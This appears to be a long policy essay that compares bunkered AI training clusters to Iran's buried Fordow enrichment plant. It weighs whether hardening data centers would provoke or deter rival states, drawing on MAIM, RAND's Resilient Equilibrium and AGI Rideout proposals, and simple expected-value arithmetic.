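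Deep bunkers for Soviet leaders were ambiguous in the same way. In the 1980s Pentagon officials described them as a means of directing a long nuclear war. But bunkers also protect the people who would order retaliation, and leaders who expect to survive an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is false. The bunkers would have been useful for either purpose, so they were weak evidence of which one Soviet leaders had in mind.

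### The disclosure of Fordow

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent, but the same machines can produce both. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, that it was building a second enrichment plant. The site was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom.

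Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that Iran had been building the plant in secret for years. President Barack Obama said the plant's "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful program, according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Inspectors went there in October, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that Iran was building it for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, already had nearly 8,700.

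The plant's small size and secrecy made American officials suspicious. They argued that 3,000 centrifuges made no commercial sense but could produce enough material for a bomb or two a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), they described the plant as "very heavily protected, very heavily disguised" and said that hiding it gave Iran the option of making weapons-grade uranium without anyone knowing.

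Iran replied that it had built the plant underground because it feared an attack. It told the IAEA in a letter that Natanz was among the threatened sites and that it wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" so that bombing would not stop its work. It said it had chosen Fordow in the second half of 2007. IAEA officials doubted this account because satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. They also found that Iran had broken its obligation to report the plant as soon as it decided to build it.

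New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* dismissed Iran's explanation as disingenuous, although Iran's fear of attack was reasonable. Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in September 2007, and it later bombed Iran. But a government trying to build a bomb would have had even more reason to expect an attack, so even a real fear would reveal very little about what the plant was for.

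### How much the burial itself revealed

After the 2025 strikes, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, praised two Pentagon specialists who had studied Fordow since 2009. He said they knew "from the very first days what this was for," because nobody puts centrifuges in a bunker complex inside a mountain "for any peaceful purpose." The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025) has the transcript.

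The intelligence agencies had been more cautious and did not treat digging alone as proof. Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* reports that satellites had spotted the digging several years before the disclosure. This gave the agencies a site to watch, but they waited until construction had progressed far enough to show what it was for. They became highly confident only in 2009, after Iran had moved equipment in.

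Their suspicion was probably right. Files that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 describe an earlier plan to make weapons-grade uranium at the site, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent there, far beyond what a power reactor needs. This doesn't show that burial is a reliable sign of a weapons program in general, because analysts could also draw on the plant's size, its secrecy and Iran's record of hiding nuclear work.

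### The zone of immunity

In November 2011, Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, told CNN that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by spreading its nuclear program over more sites, many of them hidden. He said that in about nine months nobody would be able to do anything practical to stop the program, according to The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*. His warning applied even if Iran had not decided to build a bomb. In 2012 Barak said that Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had not ordered one and first wanted to make the program too well protected for Israel to attack.

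Micah Zenko's *Would We Know if Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?* objected to Barak's reasoning. American intelligence had been watching for Khamenei's order to build a bomb as a distinct warning sign. If Khamenei was delaying that order until the program was safe from attack, an attack would have to come before a weapons program existed, so Barak had in effect made hardening itself the red line.

American leaders were in less of a hurry because they had bigger bombs. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a history of the dispute, quotes Defense Secretary Leon Panetta telling Barak that Israel could give the Iranians only "a black eye," while the United States could "take out Fordow." Both governments wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but Israel risked losing the ability to destroy the mountain site years before the United States did. How soon a state loses that leverage depends on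 its own weapons as well as on how deep the site is buried.

*Restraining an Ally* argues that Israel also encouraged fears of an imminent attack to get stronger commitments from Washington. Barak's deadline was therefore partly a bargaining tactic, and it passed without a strike. RUSI's *What is the zone of immunity?* criticized the concept as vague because people who used it seldom said how long an attack would have to delay Iran. One official might consider a strike that caused a six-month delay a failure, while another might consider it a success.

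### The strikes of June 2025

The Pentagon specialists who studied Fordow concluded that the United States had no weapon that could destroy it. Caine credited them with helping to develop one, the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb that burrows into the ground before it explodes. According to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bomb can reportedly penetrate about 60 meters, and the plant was at least 80 meters down. The planners got around this by aiming at the ventilation shafts.

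Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and American B-2 bombers joined on June 22, dropping six bombs on each of two shafts at Fordow. Iranian workers had covered the shafts with concrete a few days earlier, so the first bomb at each shaft removed the cap, the next four went down into the plant, and the sixth was a spare. The B-2s dropped two more of these bombs elsewhere, and a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*.

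American officials disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. A leaked intelligence assessment estimated a few months, the defense secretary said years, and the Pentagon's spokesman settled on one to two years (Croucher, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, 2026). The attackers could see where their bombs had entered the ground, but nobody outside Iran could inspect what was left below.

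### What is known of the buried sites since

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). By November 2026, after further strikes on nuclear facilities in a second war, Iran still had not let inspectors into the bombed sites or said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, which included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent.

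Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began, and inspectors had planned to visit on June 13. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The attack delayed Iran's program but also left the outside world knowing much less about it.

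Iran has kept working on a deeper site, Pickaxe Mountain, two kilometers from Natanz. Iran announced the project in 2020 as an underground centrifuge assembly plant, after suspected Israeli sabotage of a surface workshop. Construction sped up after the 2025 strikes and again in 2026, when workers reinforced the entrances. Croucher cites an estimate that the halls are at least 100 meters down.

Iran had an obvious defensive reason to dig at Pickaxe Mountain, as it did at Fordow, and observers still disagree about what the digging is for. *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reports that Israeli intelligence concluded Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain. CSIS analysts could neither confirm nor refute this from six years of satellite images, and thought the site was probably not yet able to enrich uranium.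 Iran's president has said that satellite images cannot settle the matter and that inspectors should visit, but his government has not let them in.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, said the work at Pickaxe Mountain violated a June 2026 agreement in which Iran promised to keep its nuclear program as it was (*Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement*, 2026). President Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb the mountain. In July, Ben-Yishai's *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) listed the obstacles: attackers would need proof of nuclear activity, more bunker-busting bombs and aim accurate to within meters.

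For more than fifteen years, Iran has been building underground to escape American and Israeli weapons, and the United States has been developing weapons to reach those sites. In September 2025 the United States ordered a prototype of a successor to the GBU-57 bunker-buster, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Grossi* (2026). Washington has treated the leverage it loses when Iran digs as something it can regain with money and time.

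### Which of the two a training cluster resembles

Hardening a missile that is already a deterrent takes away a reason to attack early, but hardening an unfinished program can create one. Iran had no bomb when it built the Fordow enrichment plant, so a government that wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb had reason to attack before the plant was finished or too well protected.

A frontier training cluster, one used to build the most advanced models, looks more like a silo if its owner also relies on it to defend the country's networks or help its armed forces. An owner who expected to lose the chips in the first hour of a war might be tempted to act early, as RAND feared American bomber commanders would. Some writers go further and compare AI compute that survives an attack to a second-strike force.

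The United States and China also already have nuclear weapons. Bombing Fordow was meant to keep Iran from acquiring the means to retaliate, but the United States already has them, so bombing an American cluster would risk nuclear war. China therefore loses less usable leverage when an American cluster is put in a bunker than Israel lost when Iran built Fordow inside a mountain. The Emirates have no nuclear weapons, so anyone attacking a cluster there would worry mainly about how the United States would respond.

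One reason to compare the cluster to Fordow is that the training run has yet to produce its model. A rival who expects that model to bring a decisive advantage would care a great deal about when the bunker closed, and its officials might start to talk about a zone of immunity. Another reason is that chips, like centrifuges, have both civilian and military uses.

Bombing has left governments unsure where Iran's uranium is, and bombing a data center might also leave a rival just as unsure. An attacker could wreck the chips and still not know whether a copy of the weights had survived, and a copy would be much easier to hide than hundreds of kilograms of uranium.

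For training, Fordow is a better comparison in terms of leverage, provided that the rival believes training could produce a decisive advantage. It is a much weaker guide to what a rival would infer about intent. Fordow looked suspicious largely because it was secret, broke Iran's reporting obligations and was too small for its stated purpose. A company can announce a data center, no comparable treaty requires it to report one, and commercial demand could explain even a very large cluster. A secret data center, or one with no plausible customers, would raise suspicion as Fordow did.

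American planners had more than fifteen years to study Fordow, Iran's buried enrichment plant, and prepare a weapon that could reach it. If a lead in AI can become decisive within months, a rival would not have time to develop a new bomb after a hardened AI cluster was finished. It would have to attack during construction, sabotage the cluster from inside or over a network, or accept that it could no longer stop the training.

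## The argument that bunkered data centers would be read as a bid to win

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any major power would try to stop a rival that came close to dominating it through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt and Wang are technology executives. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on threats of sabotage that work only while data centers are vulnerable, so they want governments to agree not to fortify data centers.

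### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They think a state could reach it through an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine an AI researcher that works about 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of advances would take a year, and a rival six months behind would be missing five years' worth.

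Other states would fear that the leader might use superintelligence to dominate them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, that even the leader's allies would worry about a loss of control. A government could therefore want the ability to stop even a program run by people it trusted.

States would start with spying and escalate to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this would have little reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position, because data centers are much easier to disrupt than to protect. To keep this situation stable, they suggest that governments explain in advance what would make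 them act, build data centers away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortifying a data center to building the missile defenses that the ABM Treaty limited, since a bunker could free its owner to bid for dominance. They consider fortification too expensive to be wise, but warn that "rumors alone can spark fears" that a rival is about to take that risk. They therefore call for formal understandings not to fortify data centers.

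One weakness of the comparison is that the ABM Treaty preserved each country's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM preserves the ability to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that MAIM is a form of preemption and liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Under the treaty, a country that never attacked had little to fear from leaving itself exposed, but under MAIM a peaceful country that left its data centers exposed could still lose them if a rival misjudged what they were for. Refusing to accept that risk is therefore weaker evidence of bad intentions than refusing to limit missile defenses would have been.

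An understanding between Washington and Beijing would also not restrain attackers who had not joined it. Since Hendrycks and colleagues made their proposal, Iranian and Ukrainian drones have given data center owners a reason to fortify that is unrelated to superintelligence.

### The four premises

The case that hardening would alarm rivals depends on four claims:

1. Rivals expect a large lead in AI to bring a decisive advantage.
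2. They count on being able to disrupt a program that threatens to produce one.
3. Hardening would take that ability away.
4. They would therefore conclude that the builder was making a bid to win, or would have to act as if it were.

The expectation of a decisive advantage sets the stakes. The claims about disruption concern leverage, and they could be true even if the rival knew exactly what the builder wanted. Only the conclusion that the builder is making a bid to win is about the builder's intent. A rival that "acts as if" this were true may not have changed its mind about the builder.

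### Whether a lead would be decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. A state might get weapons that let it overpower others without affecting their nuclear deterrents, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. Or it might achieve a "strategic monopoly" by making nuclear arsenals useless, for example by locating every missile submarine or building a missile defense that no missile could get through.

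The political scientist James Fearon thinks a strategic monopoly is very unlikely. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense. The first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Greater intelligence would not fully solve this problem, because the information needed to predict the result might not exist. For example, no computer can know in advance which plan a general will pick by flipping a coin in private.

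The threatened country could also respond by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or finding ways to deliver its weapons without missiles. Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

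This is a strong argument against the idea that a leader in AI could simply dictate terms to China, but it does less to rule out lesser dangers. Fearon accepts that advanced AI might weaken a country's ability to retaliate with its present forces, and says the country would then build more or different weapons. If the lead grew within months, the country might not finish them in time. He also thinks AI could help a state seize territory in some contexts, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. An American lead might help defeat such an attack, so Chinese leaders could want to stop an American program even if they never expected to lose their deterrent.

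Leaders may also disagree with Fearon. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what decision-makers believe it can do. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate AI's military potential to an insecure rival, though he doubts that the American government could make itself heard over companies trying to attract investors.

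In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed artificial superintelligence (ASI). Delaney reached this figure after considering the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence. It is one analyst's judgment, and there is little public evidence about Chinese beliefs.

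### What Chinese leaders seem to expect

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organizations associated with the United States. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that current types of language models will lead to superintelligence.

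Other Americans see a race already under way. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, cites a plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in Chinese AI infrastructure, announced within days of OpenAI's Stargate project. It also cites reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. This evidence suggests that the Chinese government considers AI very important, but governments also invest heavily in industries and guard their secrets without expecting those industries to help them dominate the world.

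The two countries' developers also describe their goals differently. Jason Ross Arnold observes that the major American laboratories openly say they want human-level AI or superintelligence, while leading Chinese laboratories speak of a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025). His essay appeared in *AI Frontiers*, an online publication that Hendrycks edits.

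Most of this evidence concerns whether China is racing, but the case against hardening depends on what Chinese leaders think would happen if the United States won. A government with no plan to build superintelligence could still fear someone else's. It could also keep that fear out of public statements, since admitting it would reveal how much it valued the ability to interfere.

Chinese views could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race may convince China that it must race too. They quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who took that literally would already expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage.

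### Whether rivals count on sabotage

In April 2025 Delaney and Peter Wildeford published an early critique of MAIM, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that AI progress is much harder to deter than a nuclear attack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can be almost certain of retaliating, whereas an AI developer can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. An attack on the developer might also fail, and it could bring terrible retaliation. An American policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

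China's options for physical attack on the American mainland look especially poor. Delaney notes that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that American officials would know were carrying conventional warheads. Those officials might mistake a strike on a data center for the start of a nuclear war. Chinese leaders therefore get little usable leverage from the threat of such an attack, and putting an American data center underground would take away only part of it.

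Even a successful attack might cause only a short delay. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If the factories keep delivering on schedule and the owners have somewhere to install the new chips, the stock will return to its old level in about eleven months. That delay would be a serious nuisance in ordinary competition, but it could decide the outcome if AI systems were completing a decade of research in a year. The value of being able to destroy a data center therefore depends heavily on whether leads in AI grow as fast as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

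A government would also have to know when to attack. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that chips and data centers are visible, but that better algorithms may matter just as much and are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. An observer could miss a breakthrough, or see a country stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence.

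Bunkers could make such mistakes more common. Analysts who cannot see what matters most may give too much weight to what they can see, such as a large excavation, which is easy to spot from a satellite. Once the roof is on, analysts can see even less of what goes on inside.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation. A threat of sabotage can deter even if the victim cannot identify the attacker. Governments also don't need a precise threshold, since rivals have avoided bringing down the American power grid even though they don't know exactly what response that would bring. They add that most projections allow months or years for a recursion to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

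The best point opponents of hardening make is that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. Some Chinese officials could have sabotage plans that a bunker would spoil, even if China has not adopted MAIM as a policy. But the published evidence does not show that Chinese leaders rely on such plans for their security.

Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This second reason is getting weaker because AI systems now do much of AI engineering, which they think may be the early stage of recursive self-improvement. They allow for an exception if leaders could plainly see a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. The United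 States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again to avoid a decisive disadvantage.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these estimates put the probability that MAIM works at about 25 percent. The case against hardening does not depend on whether the United States would back down, and without that step the probability is 42 percent. Delaney's estimates therefore imply that China would probably not carry out such sabotage, but few governments would willingly give up an option they had a 42 percent chance of using.

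Chinese leaders might rather copy an American program than destroy it. Mueller suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that Chinese leaders could let American companies work out how to develop the technology and expect China to put the results to better use. They would then need spies inside the American program and would have good reason to leave its data centers running.

### What burial costs and what it leaves exposed

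Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend a data center on the surface against hypersonic missiles, so a state determined to protect one might try to bury it. They estimate that this could take three to five times as long as building a standard data center and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. If a surface site takes two years, an underground one could take six to ten. Money spent on digging would not be available for chips. Engineers would also have to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and could hardly enlarge it if the next model needed ten times as many chips.

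These are rough figures for a frontier project. A smaller data center in an old mine would be a more modest project, but the Russian estimate of two to five times the usual cost suggests that even this would be expensive.

Burial would also leave the owner vulnerable to hackers, disloyal employees, sabotage during the long construction period, and threats against assets unrelated to AI, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The site would still need electricity. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and report that everyone they asked agreed that a national superintelligence project would use too much energy to hide. Intelligence specialists told them that dividing the cluster among distant sites would not help, because the links between the sites would be too vulnerable.

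A rival could also still try to steal the model, since rock and concrete don't stop theft by someone who works inside the building. A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that stealing a leader's weights is arguably sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

Burial alone would therefore mainly protect the chips from physical attack, which a rival would be very reluctant to launch against a nuclear-armed owner anyway.

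The claim that hardening removes a rival's ability to interfere is more convincing when the builder also closes the other routes to interference. It could screen its staff, isolate its networks and stop buying components from the rival. It could also threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, which the same comment calls "effective hardening." A government that made such a threat credible might take away more of its rival's leverage than it could by moving its data centers underground.

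This is a difficulty for Hendrycks and colleagues, because rivals have less reason to panic about a buried data center if it remains vulnerable. Their warning about rumors can still hold, since foreign leaders may not know how much leverage they would keep. But then the danger comes from misjudgment, which better information about the bunker's limits could reduce.

The construction period could still be dangerous. The comment suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage a project that tried to build a large underground data center. If construction took six years or more, a rival would have a long time to make such threats and might feel growing pressure to act on them before the site was finished, as Israeli leaders did over Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow.

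### Whether a bunker would look like a bid to win

A Chinese analyst looking for a link between hardening and a bid to win could find one in American publications. Delaney's recommendations depend on whether the reader would rather have the United States race or have MAIM restrain it. He recommends that those who prefer racing support hardening data centers in advance. For those who prefer MAIM, he suggests building in remote places and not seeking the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch and, if necessary, interfere. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of hardening, concealment and threats of massive retaliation. They consider it risky, but it would preserve the possibility of "decisive US victory."

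Harris and Harris connect protection to winning even more directly. They want the United States to slow China's progress, secure its own laboratories against theft, and then push toward superintelligence it can control. In their view, the United States has no real lead until it has secured its research, because China can steal whatever American companies discover. None of these authors makes American policy, but a foreign analyst might reasonably wonder whether officials think the same way.

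The same publications also give innocent reasons for protection. Harris and Harris visited a data center, which they valued at $2 billion, with former special forces operators to assess its security. One operator judged that a cheap attack could destroy a key component of such a site, and the data center's security lead said it would then take at least six months to get the facility running again. An operator also said that simple additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack. Any owner would want to fix a weakness like that, and insurers and lenders would probably insist on it. Delaney also advises readers who favor racing to invest in commitments that would convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it, so a state could harden its data centers and try to reassure its rival at the same time.

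If a lead of months could prove decisive, a government racing for it would probably not want to wait several extra years for a tunnel. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that defending against sabotage in the near term would greatly reduce competitiveness. A racing state might still train its current models on the surface while digging a site for later ones. Even so, an observer should not assume that racing builders are much more likely than patient ones to bury their data centers.

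The expense of a bunker makes it more suspicious. An owner worried about drones can buy interceptors and a backup site for far less than a bunker that would survive a major power's heaviest bombs. If the owner pays for the bunker anyway, foreign officials will ask which attacker it has in mind.

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a rival's hardening of its AI program could provide "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions." But the rival they describe has already refused to negotiate and ignored both demands for transparency and milder forms of pressure, so most of the confirmation would come from those refusals.

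In the earlier numerical example, the observer restrained itself as long as it was more than two thirds sure that the builder was defensive. If most defensive builders would harden, a bunker alone left it about 74 percent sure. Now suppose the builder also refuses inspection, and that 30 percent of defensive builders and 90 percent of racing ones would refuse. The observer is then only 49 percent sure that the builder is defensive, so it races.

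Defensive builders might refuse more often than that, because inspectors could learn commercial and military secrets. If 70 percent would refuse, the estimate falls only to 69 percent and the observer still shows restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja's inference is therefore sound only if peaceful states would usually accept inspection. No government has yet agreed to let a rival inspect its frontier AI data centers.

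If the major powers formally agreed not to bury data centers, a peaceful state would have a strong reason to comply, so a state that dug anyway would attract much more suspicion. Iran's reporting obligations made Fordow more suspicious in the same way.

American analysts already draw conclusions about China from its bunkers. When Harris and Harris explain why the United States cannot trust China enough to cooperate on superintelligence, they mention an underground command complex near Beijing big enough to hold ten Pentagons, along with China's growing nuclear arsenal and its reported unwillingness to discuss that arsenal. A government might build such a complex simply to survive a war, and the United States has bunkers for the same purpose. But Harris and Harris treat the complex as one more sign of bad intentions in a country they already distrust, and Chinese analysts could easily treat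 a bunkered American data center the same way.

### When a rival might act without inferring anything

A rival might also respond to hardening even if it believed the builder meant no harm. The builder could sincerely promise not to use superintelligence against anyone, but the promise would have to hold after the builder had become too strong for others to punish. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts it would want to constrain itself that much. Even a rival that trusted the builder's intentions could still fear that the builder would lose control of the system.

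This form of the case against hardening is more logical because it does not require anyone to infer a motive from the construction. It requires that the rival expects the program to yield a decisive advantage, had a usable way to stop it, and loses that option when the site is hardened. The evidence for the last two conditions is weak for an American data center that is merely underground. They would be easier to meet if the United States combined burial with tight security and credible threats of retaliation, and if its AI systems were visibly taking over their own development.

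In that situation the program would frighten rivals with or without a bunker. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that an American project to build superintelligence in the desert would "inevitably raise alarm" even though it would be easy to spot by satellite and hit with missiles. Burying the project would mostly change how soon rivals felt they had to act.

Russia may have more reason than China to act early. China can hope to catch up or copy the leader, but Russia is years behind and has few chips. Delaney thinks this gives it a stronger motive for sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in its position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Russia also has thousands of nuclear warheads, so it could still threaten other targets even if it could no longer reach the data centers.

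## The argument that protected AI compute makes war less likely

Several researchers at RAND think that protecting AI compute would make war less likely. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they fear that a race for advanced AI could end in an attack. But they would rather leave an attacker with nothing to gain than have each side threaten the other's data centers.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers an alternative to MAIM, under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four elements:

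- formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs, along with joint work on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons;
- better intelligence about foreign AI programs, and about accidents and misuse;
- enough investment in developing and using AI that the United States does not fall decisively behind;
- resilience, which Mazarr puts at the center of the strategy.

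Part of the resilience program would ensure that nobody could carry out a preemptive attack on American AI. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening its components, defending them against physical and online attacks, and adding spares. The rest of the program would help society get through AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

Mazarr objects that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" (mutual assured destruction). In his view, the nuclear peace held because each superpower could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by attacking first. Under MAIM, each side would be ready to attack first on ambiguous evidence, and would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia."

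Hendrycks and Khoja reject RAND researchers' related complaint that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive." They say a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. On that view, a bunker around the program protects an attack already under way. The two sides disagree about whether a training run that has not yet harmed anyone can be aggression, and governments have not agreed on an answer.

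Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. These goals conflict, because if China did the same, each government would know less about the other, and the fear of a hidden breakthrough could grow. Hardening without hiding avoids much of this problem, because a data center buried deep enough to survive a strike gains less from secrecy than a vulnerable one.

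His criticism of MAIM also weakens the case for bunkers. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, Chinese planners already have little temptation to attack American compute, and burying it would reduce that temptation only slightly. Protection would matter more for a program concentrated at a few sites, such as the 5-gigawatt campus that the Emirates originally planned.

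### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that governments may race recklessly to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they expect the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. AGI here means AI that can match people across a wide range of important tasks. The strategy's name recalls Cold War planning, in which a force that could ride out an attack did not have to launch at the first warning.

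Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their Rideout strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster however AI develops. They say it is "not a strategy for winning the race" and would not slow progress either.

An anonymous reviewer, in *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), gives a longer list of measures that includes hardening, dispersal and redundancy for infrastructure, protection for personnel, and two new government bodies. A Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up work on countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would monitor foreign programs. The reviewer doubts that all this would be relatively cheap, as Frelinger and Mueller describe it, because it would divert engineers and money from making better models.

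According to the reviewer, Frelinger and Mueller expect American restraint and a defensive posture to calm adversaries, but pay too little attention to how Beijing might read the same measures. The reviewer says Chinese leaders could see hardening as "preparation for technological monopoly" but offers no evidence that they do. Mueller knew of the problem, because he had written about the trade-off between protection and reassurance seven months earlier.

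The claim that Rideout is not about winning may not reassure Beijing much. One of the strategy's stated aims is to avoid disruption to American technological progress, and if the United States is ahead, uninterrupted progress may keep it there. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), another RAND researcher, presents resilience as a core element of a competitive national AI strategy. A Chinese analyst who read both could reasonably conclude that a country might protect its compute to win as well as to avoid disaster.

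### How protection could prevent a strike or provoke one

The case for protection starts with the temptation to attack exposed compute, since a fairly cheap attack might set back a program that cost many billions of dollars. Protection makes the attack less likely to work, so a rival has less to gain from it. The owner has less reason to rush or to attack first because it is confident that its program would survive. Both sides can have bunkers, since a bunker does not damage anyone else's data centers.

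RAND researchers quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025) describe when leaders might "roll the iron dice" and attack. Leaders would have to believe that AGI was about to shift the balance of power irrevocably and leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting an equally ruinous general war. Hardening AI compute weakens the belief that force would succeed, and even frightened leaders have little reason to order an attack they expect to fail.

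Suppose a rival would lose 100 if a dangerous AI program succeeded, and would lose another 30 by attacking it, mostly through retaliation. An attack would have a 50 percent chance of stopping an exposed program but only a 10 percent chance of stopping a buried one. If the rival knows the program is dangerous, attacking is worth 50 − 30 = 20 while the program is exposed and 10 − 30 = −20 once it is buried. The rival therefore has a reason to attack before the bunker is finished, but not afterward.

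But the rival may not yet know whether the program is dangerous, and the bunker may take years to build. If the program will stay exposed, the rival does best to wait, because it can still attack later. Once digging starts, waiting loses that option. If the rival thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the program is dangerous, an immediate attack prevents an expected loss of 35 and causes a loss of 30, so it attacks. At 50 percent, the attack would prevent an expected loss of only 25, so the rival holds back. By the time it learns the truth, the bunker is finished and an attack is no longer worthwhile.

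With these numbers, the bunker prevents a possible war if the rival's estimate is below 60 percent and causes an immediate one if it is higher. This favors protecting compute early, before many people consider it dangerous. It also favors air defenses and dispersal among existing sites, which an owner can finish sooner than a tunnel. The calculation assumes that a rival that waited would learn in time what the program was for. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about AI will ever be good enough to justify starting a war, and a rival that shared this doubt would have less to lose once the bunker was finished.

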